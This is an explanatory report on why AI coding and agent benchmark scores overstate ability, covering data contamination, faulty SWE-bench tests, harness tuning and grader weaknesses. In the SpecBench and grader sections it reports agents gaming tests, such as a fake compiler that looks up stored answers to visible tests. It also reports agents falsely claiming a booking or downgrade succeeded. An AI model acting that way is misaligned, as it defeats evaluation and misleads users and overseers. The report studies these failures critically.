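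The 112% gain reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from an experiment on training data, not from choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on data of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the site. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with a language model judging the answers. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, and the last figure is 112% higher than the first. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement didn't extend to general knowledge.

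LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters and doesn't represent the live site. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those on the live leaderboard. But Goodhart's law implies that this correlation may not hold for models trained on data from the site. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on such data raises scores on similar prompts, but weaker evidence about how much it would raise a rating on the live leaderboard.

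### Specialising in the tasks that get tested

A developer can also raise its score honestly and still leave users worse off. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer that improves its system only at the kinds of task a benchmark covers. In their model, the scores are accurate and owe nothing to contamination or luck.

For example, a developer might divide its effort between handling refunds in English and in Thai, which customers need equally often. In a simple version of the model, the system's two skills are numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, and its score in each language equals its skill. If the public test is only in English, the developer maximises its test score with a skill of 1 in English and 0 in Thai, which averages 0.5 across customers. An even split would give 0.71 in both languages. The system would also score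 perfectly on a fresh English test, so the fresh-copy method can't detect this problem.

Truong and colleagues prove that when an evaluator doesn't know every kind of task that matters, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result for society. The proof constructs a case in which the test fails, so it doesn't imply that every public test does harm.

One recommendation is to draw the test at random and keep the draw secret. The developer then prepares for everything it thinks might come up, possibly including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. But a developer that is sure the test will be in English still has no reason to work on Thai. Society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the tasks that matter and the tasks the developer expects, where B is the most that the choice of system can change any task's score and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Since the loss can't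 exceed B anyway, the guarantee is useful only when the distance is below a quarter.

Secrecy also becomes less protective as the developer sees more tests. With 400 kinds of task, and a developer whose initial expectations are right, the paper's guarantee provides no assurance once the developer has seen about 133 tasks. That takes 33 rounds if the evaluator uses four tasks each time, but four rounds if it uses 32. But fewer tasks make each score noisier, and the standard error is nearly three times as large with four tasks as with 32.

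The evaluator can recover by finding what its test misses, for instance from users' complaints, and adding it. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the evaluator began by testing only four of eight skills. Society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected this, but peaked and then fell if it did. The developers were simulated too, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on beliefs that outsiders can't always measure. Corrections may also be slow in practice. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

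### Scores that include the harness

Agent developers can also tune the harness, which sets the tools, the time and token limits, and what happens after an error. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites a case in which researchers raised the score of the same GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 percentage points with a better harness.

Marie compared the benchmark tables that four companies published with new models in early September 2026. Anthropic and Google both listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. Google copied its figure from Anthropic's announcement, so it does not independently confirm the score. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7% respectively. Marie attributes such gaps to some mix of differences in benchmark versions, harnesses,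 tools, budgets and scoring rules.

Reusing a rival's published score can be fairer than running its model in an unfamiliar harness. Marie thinks the problem is unequal effort. A company may search through many configurations for its new model and run it at the highest reasoning setting, then compare its score with older scores that rivals obtained at lower settings. Choosing the best of many configurations inflates a score just as choosing the best of many variants does.

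Rankings can stay the same despite some of this. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench in both companies' tables, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. But the launch scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, were 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is a range of 1.7 points, and a change of harness can easily shift a score by more than that.

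## Leaked answers and faulty tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Answers to the best-known benchmarks for coding agents leaked into models' training data, and many of the tests were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later.

### From a bug report to a graded task

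On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, someone who finds a bug opens an issue describing it. A developer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes new tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code).

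The grader applies the patch and runs two kinds of test that the agent cannot see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, and show whether the patch has broken anything else. The trial passes only if all the tests pass.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files, then dropped any without a fail-to-pass test. That left 2,294 tasks. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them.

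This method takes little work because each task comes with ready-made tests for grading. But the developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and a test may require details that aren't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue is about a function that ignores one of its options. To pass, the agent's patch must produce a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read.

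OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to remove such tasks. They screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers rating each one from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI excluded a task if any one of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and with other faults included, OpenAI dropped 68.3%. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest ones as possible.

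GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the filtered tasks, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks.

### The February 2026 audit and the ceiling it implies

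The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which was slow by earlier standards. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict, enforcing details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't specified in the issue, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

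In one of the overly strict tasks, the agent has to change a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes so that the diagrams include type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. If an agent gives its helper another name, or doesn't need one, the import fails and the agent fails the task, even if its diagrams are correct.

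OpenAI's example of tests that check too much involves a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three issues with the function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The audit implies a ceiling on the score. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, a system that could pass none of the flawed tasks could score at most

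(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best system scores 80.9%, which would leave only 13 or 14 tasks to gain. The benchmark would be nearly saturated, even though agents still appear to fail one task in five.

The other 362 tasks don't lower this ceiling. OpenAI left them out of the audit because o3 could solve them consistently, so any faults they have don't make them impossible. But the ceiling depends on the assumption that no model can pass the flawed tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had solved, so their contribution to that rise is unknown.

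### Evidence that models had seen the answers

An agent can pass the diagram task by guessing the name `get_annotation`, inferring it from the rest of the code, or recalling it from training data. For another task, OpenAI could see from GPT-5.2's written reasoning that the model was recalling training data. The tests for that task, an issue in the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This is ordinary knowledge about Django today, but a developer working on the issue at the time couldn't have known it.

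To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. A judge model recorded how much information in the responses wasn't in the prompts, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, along with the lines beneath it that the fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition that the fix had added to Django's login code, but put it before the lines that look for a username in a second place, so it would have blocked some valid logins. That makes the example slightly weaker than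 OpenAI suggests. OpenAI published only selected examples and didn't give the share of tasks each model could recall.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts showed each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, then revealed more round by round, checking after each round for correct details the model had not yet been shown. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of leakage, because the 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well might do from the description.

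Chen and colleagues also measured how much familiarity raises scores. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and renamed the project's own files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example), all without changing the code's behaviour. These changes lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points across the models, and renaming had the largest effect. To check that the changes hadn't made the tasks harder, the researchers applied them to tasks created after the models' release. On those tasks, the changes made agents take more steps but did not lower their pass rate.

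This is good evidence that the public scores depend partly on familiarity. It is weaker evidence of memorised answers, because changing the names also removes the advantage an agent gets from knowing Django's code. The agents spent most of the extra steps exploring the code.

A third way to detect contamination is to compare an agent's code with the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, counts how many runs of 12 consecutive tokens (words or symbols) appear in both. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each shared more than half of their runs with the original on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly compares passing patches with the reference fix and looks for a cluster of near-identical patches. Such comparisons can catch wholesale copying but would miss an agent that wrote its own solution and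 remembered only the name `get_annotation`, which can be enough to pass an overly strict test.

Comparing pass rates on older and newer tasks can reveal memorisation without a search for copied text. Jimenez and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on tasks from before that year as on newer ones. But the models solved so few tasks that any effect of memorisation would have been hard to see.

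### Why exposure pays most on faulty tasks

Remembering a fix helps a model little on tasks it could have solved anyway. If a model passes 95% of sound tasks without remembering any fixes, perfect recall can raise its pass rate on them by at most 5 percentage points. Recall can add up to 95 points on faulty tasks if the model would otherwise pass only 5% of them because it can't work out what the tests require through skill alone.

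Suppose SWE-bench Verified has 418 sound tasks and 82 faulty ones. One model solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, for 397 passes and a score of 79.4%. Another solves 92% of the sound tasks but has memorised enough about 20 faulty ones to pass them. It gets 405 passes and scores 81%, so the model that is worse at programming ranks higher.

As models improve, they have fewer sound tasks left to solve, so more of the remaining differences between their scores come from the faulty ones. The last few points on such a benchmark therefore best reflect exposure to the tasks in training. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, because training had given them information that the underspecified tests required, but it gives no figures. Some models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done, which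 is a real skill but not the one most people have in mind when they compare these scores.

### How many tasks are faulty

An earlier check for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), estimated a much lower share of faulty tasks, between 5% and 10%. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of the other unsolved tasks is invalid, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

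The 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share is at least that high because OpenAI left most of the tasks out of its audit. The two reviews also disagree about difficult tasks. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of those they inspected, while OpenAI's engineers found material flaws in 59%. Brand and Denain inspected only 40 tasks, but the 95% interval around their figure extends only to about 50%. The difference is odd because they chose tasks that no leading system could solve, where faults should be most common, and judged them strictly to get an upper bound. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, which may have let them notice more flaws, but neither publication contains enough detail to establish the cause.

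Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, report an even higher figure, flagging 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) as overspecified. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones.

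Their definition is broader than OpenAI's. A test that accepts only one of several reasonable choices counts as overspecified even if most programmers would make that choice, so some of the 117 flagged tasks are quite possible to pass. On average, the top 30 systems on the leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest, so about 36 passes per system, or 7 percentage points of its score, came from tasks whose tests check for more than the task descriptions specify.

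The pass rate on flagged tasks might be low because those tasks are harder, not because their tests are unfair. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions don't support, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. When the model could leave those tests alone, it changed none of them.

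If every patch that passed regrading is correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. These gains are upper limits, because a loosened test can miss real errors and some of the patches are probably wrong. The model that edited the tests was also one of the two judges, so its edits aren't fully independent support for its earlier verdicts.

### SWE-bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

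The company Scale AI had designed SWE-bench Pro to avoid many of these problems. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) took its public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected these licences to deter companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from start-ups, and kept another 858 tasks secret to test for overfitting later. Each of the 731 public tasks comes with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names used in the tests. An agent given a description in this format would have known to create `get_annotation`.

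When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro on 23 February 2026, it had found some contamination in it, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to switch. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, in which the most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one, so code that still required an address could pass. In another, the original developers had written tests that matched their own mistake, so a correct solution would fail. A commenter who had audited the whole public set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

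OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But the starting score depends on the setup, since Deng and colleagues list GPT-5 at 41.8% in their own runs.

OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran tests and read the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

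OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts, and low-coverage tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that called for a single space when the hidden test required two.

A score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passes, which is more than the number of sound tasks. The agent-assisted review left 531 sound tasks, and the engineers left 482. Even if a system with this score passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 of the 249 by the second.

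Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers, which is about 30 and 69 tasks. If the system passed all of those, it must still have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with some other fault. It could have done so by guessing well, by remembering the answer or by looking it up. (The Decoder reports that some models copied fixes from the projects' own version histories.)

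Some broken tasks lower the score because their tests are too strict or their prompts too vague, while others raise it because their tests have low coverage. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% therefore doesn't give a ceiling on the score. Correcting the score would require knowing which systems passed which broken tasks, and why. Even a sound test can accept a patch that the project's maintainers would reject.

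### Scale AI's repaired version

In October 2026 researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, including a lead author on the original paper, released *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that automated audits had reported. The table groups the tasks by their main fault.

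| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
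| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But about half of them had faults in the grading software or environment, which Dan and colleagues often fixed by running fewer unnecessary tests. Excluding those tasks and the miscellaneous ones leaves 212, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two groups may have objected to different tasks.

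Dan and colleagues corrected instructions and almost never changed the hidden tests. One task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", and all five systems failed. Once the instructions said to remove ".app", all five passed. A repaired task was released only if an engineer who hadn't seen the original could pass the tests with a solution written from the new instructions.

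This approach avoids the main risk of loosening tests, which is that wrong patches start to pass. But it gives the agent more help, so the task no longer measures whether the agent can work out the missing detail itself. The researchers discarded tasks where stating the detail would have given away the solution.

The repairs changed results a great deal. In a group of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, every system tested on the original version had failed the same 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Memorisation is a poor explanation for that change, because the answers were already public before the repair, though it may still contribute to scores in general. Dan and colleagues cut off agents' internet access during the test, but acknowledge that this can't remove what a model learned in training.

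Eleven systems score between 87.2% and 99.4% on the repaired benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 fails only four tasks. The scores are probably more valid now, but they no longer separate the best systems. Scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks vary more, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but they don't separate the top four systems either.

### What developers report now

Some developers kept reporting scores on these benchmarks after the audits. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 listed a SWE-bench Pro score with a warning that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote covering three benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic's headline figures excluded the tasks that its screening had flagged.

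Others have switched benchmarks. In mid-June, before OpenAI's audit appeared, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that this raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. By September, DeepSWE was appearing in the results tables that developers publish when they launch models. The original SWE-bench team has moved on to other kinds of test, including ProgramBench, released in May 2026, in which models write software from scratch.

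Companies also publish scores on their own benchmarks. Ganhotra's examples include OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. A private benchmark is harder to leak, but OpenAI didn't describe Expert-SWE's tasks or how they were checked, and it gave no results for other companies' models. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that covers what reviewers removed, any unstated test requirements and how the benchmark's owners limited leaks. OpenAI's own audits would fall short of that standard because it didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

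## Tests that check less than the job requires

OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct code, but even a fair test may check only part of the work. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that passing SWE-bench's tests is evidence only about the behaviour they exercise, while the patch becomes part of a codebase that people have to maintain.

### How effort moves to the checked part

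Suppose the online shop's grader checks only whether the database shows the correct refund. Customers also need an accurate explanation, for instance that the shop doesn't refund delivery charges. The agent gets the refund right in 80% of trials and the explanation right in 70%. If the two are independent, it gets both right in 56% of trials.

The team then tries an instruction to issue refunds as early in the conversation as possible. Correct refunds rise to 90%, but the agent asks fewer questions and gets only 50% of explanations right. The share of customers who get both a correct refund and a correct explanation falls to 45%. The team keeps the instruction anyway, because the pass rate counts only refunds and has risen by 10 points. A team that keeps only changes that raise the pass rate would also discard an instruction that improved explanations without affecting refunds.

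Nobody has cheated here, just as nobody cheated when the developer worked on English and neglected Thai. The unchecked part of the job gets worse because it competes with the checked part, in this case over how long the agent talks to the customer before acting. Where the two parts don't compete, the unchecked part may stay as it was, and some changes improve both.

### What maintainers would merge

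In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published a study of this gap in coding. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without being told where each patch came from. GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches.

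The main analysis counts a patch as rejected if it failed the automated tests. To check this assumption, the maintainers also looked at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found a valid one for only one task. (The sample was small and not random.)

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. METR therefore also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

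METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. By a rough calculation from the published counts, maintainers would reject about 62% of them before adjustment and about 43% after it. The adjusted figure is a 24-point drop divided by the roughly 56% of the agents' attempts that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

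The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but didn't solve the problem in the issue, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Claude models on code quality. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their automated pass rates.

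If optimising against tests draws effort away from everything else, the gap between the pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate should widen as models improve. It did widen, by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5 this is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that held the record when they came out, it widened by 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it narrowed. METR calls this weak evidence. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't fit the theory, because it mostly improved code quality, which the tests don't check.

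METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. Some other conditions were unrealistic too. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

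### Stricter graders for newer models

In work on 2026 models, researchers have mostly tried to build maintainers' standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark belongs to Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and less important quality criteria. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

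One task asks for a single function to replace the various ways the project prints warnings. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The patch would have passed an ordinary test of the program's output, because what appears on screen is currently the same. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, so the maintainer blocked the patch.

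Some of FrontierCode's other checks address faults in older benchmarks. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. A language model can also adapt the benchmark's tests to the names an agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail just because it has no helper called `get_annotation`.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.3% and 42.8%. The six models listed on both versions are within 8 points of each other on 1.1 but spread over almost 22 on 2.0, and one of them, SWE-2, drops from third place to last. Because the tasks and criteria changed together, the scores can't show how much of this is due to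 the stricter criteria.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also uses blockers for what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Nearly half of the 100 tasks come with control patches, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, that the grader has to classify correctly. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and on 80 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott chose tasks that are hard for current models, so these scores don't estimate performance on ordinary work.

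None of these figures is a merge rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for example, charts the weighted score and leaves out the separate pass rate. To find out whether METR's 24-point gap has closed, someone would have to show maintainers the newer models' passing patches, with human patches mixed in.

### Visible tests and held-out combinations

Maintainers' time is expensive. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured a similar gap with tests alone. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, each to build a whole program from a written specification. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines and the largest an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests as often as it likes, and these check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then check the same features in combination. The measure is

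gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The specification already requires the features to work together, so the held-out tests add no requirements. For each task, a reference program passes both sets of tests.

Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under three ways of searching for a solution. This gap was larger for weaker models than for stronger ones, despite almost equal visible scores, so the visible tests would have given a team almost no basis for choosing a model.

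In one database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups in SQL queries. Each piece passed its own tests, but when a query combined the operations, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

Larger programs have more combinations to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, a measure of the bad cases, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But the fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so length predicts the gap poorly for any particular run.

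Search can make the problem worse by choosing the wrong candidate. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a fake that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the fake because it used only the visible score to choose. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, much less common than failures to combine features.

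In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran alone, but the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 after 100. Prompting the agent to review its own work for signs of gaming helped in some settings, but on a second benchmark one version of the prompt raised the rate of false gains from 44% to 65%.

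Zhao and colleagues call all of these gaps "reward hacking", which is too broad. A real speed-up in one operation can disappear in full training because that operation takes little of the total time. Combining features is also harder than building them separately, so an honest but weaker programmer would do worse on SpecBench's held-out tests too. The benchmark's own results also suggest that not every gap is reward hacking. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, as expected if the agent had lacked only the incentive to make features work together. But on several other tasks the gap barely changed, and on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. The gap is good evidence that visible scores overstate quality, but it doesn't show how much of the overstatement comes from optimisation. A small gap doesn't prove a program correct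 either, because the held-out tests are also finite.

### One-sided tests

A suite can leave out an entire kind of case. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. During development, the compiler had been tested on a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that called a two-parameter function with three numbers. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so accepting invalid ones never lowered the compiler's score.

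Anthropic met the same problem when it built evaluations for web search in its Claude app. If every task needs a search, a model that always searches gets full marks, even though it would make users wait for unnecessary searches on questions such as who founded Apple. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that Claude should answer from what it already knows. On a suite with 50 questions of each kind, a model that always searches would score 50%. Anthropic reports that finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation.

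Including a few requests that the agent should refuse may not be enough. Suppose the shop's suite has 90 valid refund requests and 10 that the agent should refuse. An agent that pays everyone scores 90%, beating a careful agent that gets 88% of each kind right. Separate pass rates would expose the difference, because the agent that pays everyone would score 100% on valid requests and 0% on those it should refuse.

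### When the grader rejects a better answer

Checking more things can create the opposite error. On a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result. Anthropic reports that it failed the task as written. The original *τ-bench* passes a trial only if the final database matches the expected one, and a grader of that kind fails any solution its designer didn't foresee. (An airline might not agree that the loophole was the better answer. The task's author has to decide whose interests count.)

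Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, but whose grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it, so tuning an agent on those tasks would have taught it to disregard the user's stated goal.

Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced and not the exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. This doesn't mean checking only whether the program runs. For an agent that repairs a login flaw, Anthropic's example combines tests of empty and missing passwords with a rubric for code quality, three programs that scan the code for faults, and a check that the security log recorded the blocked attempt. (The example also requires certain tool calls, but Anthropic says that it shows the full range of graders and that most teams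 need fewer.)

### Fluent reports of success

A language model can grade qualities that are hard to test in code, but it may rely on an agent's own account of its work. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They compared a model grader's verdicts on transcripts from *τ-bench* and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with the benchmarks' own checks of what the agent had done. The important figure is the false-pass rate, the share of failed trials that the grader passes.

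With a general rubric written by hand, the grader passed 9 of 52 failed trials on *τ-bench* (17%) and 23 of 47 on WebShop (49%). In one of the *τ-bench* trials, the booking tool returned an error for a payment amount that didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. In another, the agent described the savings from a downgrade it never made. The grader gave both trials high scores.

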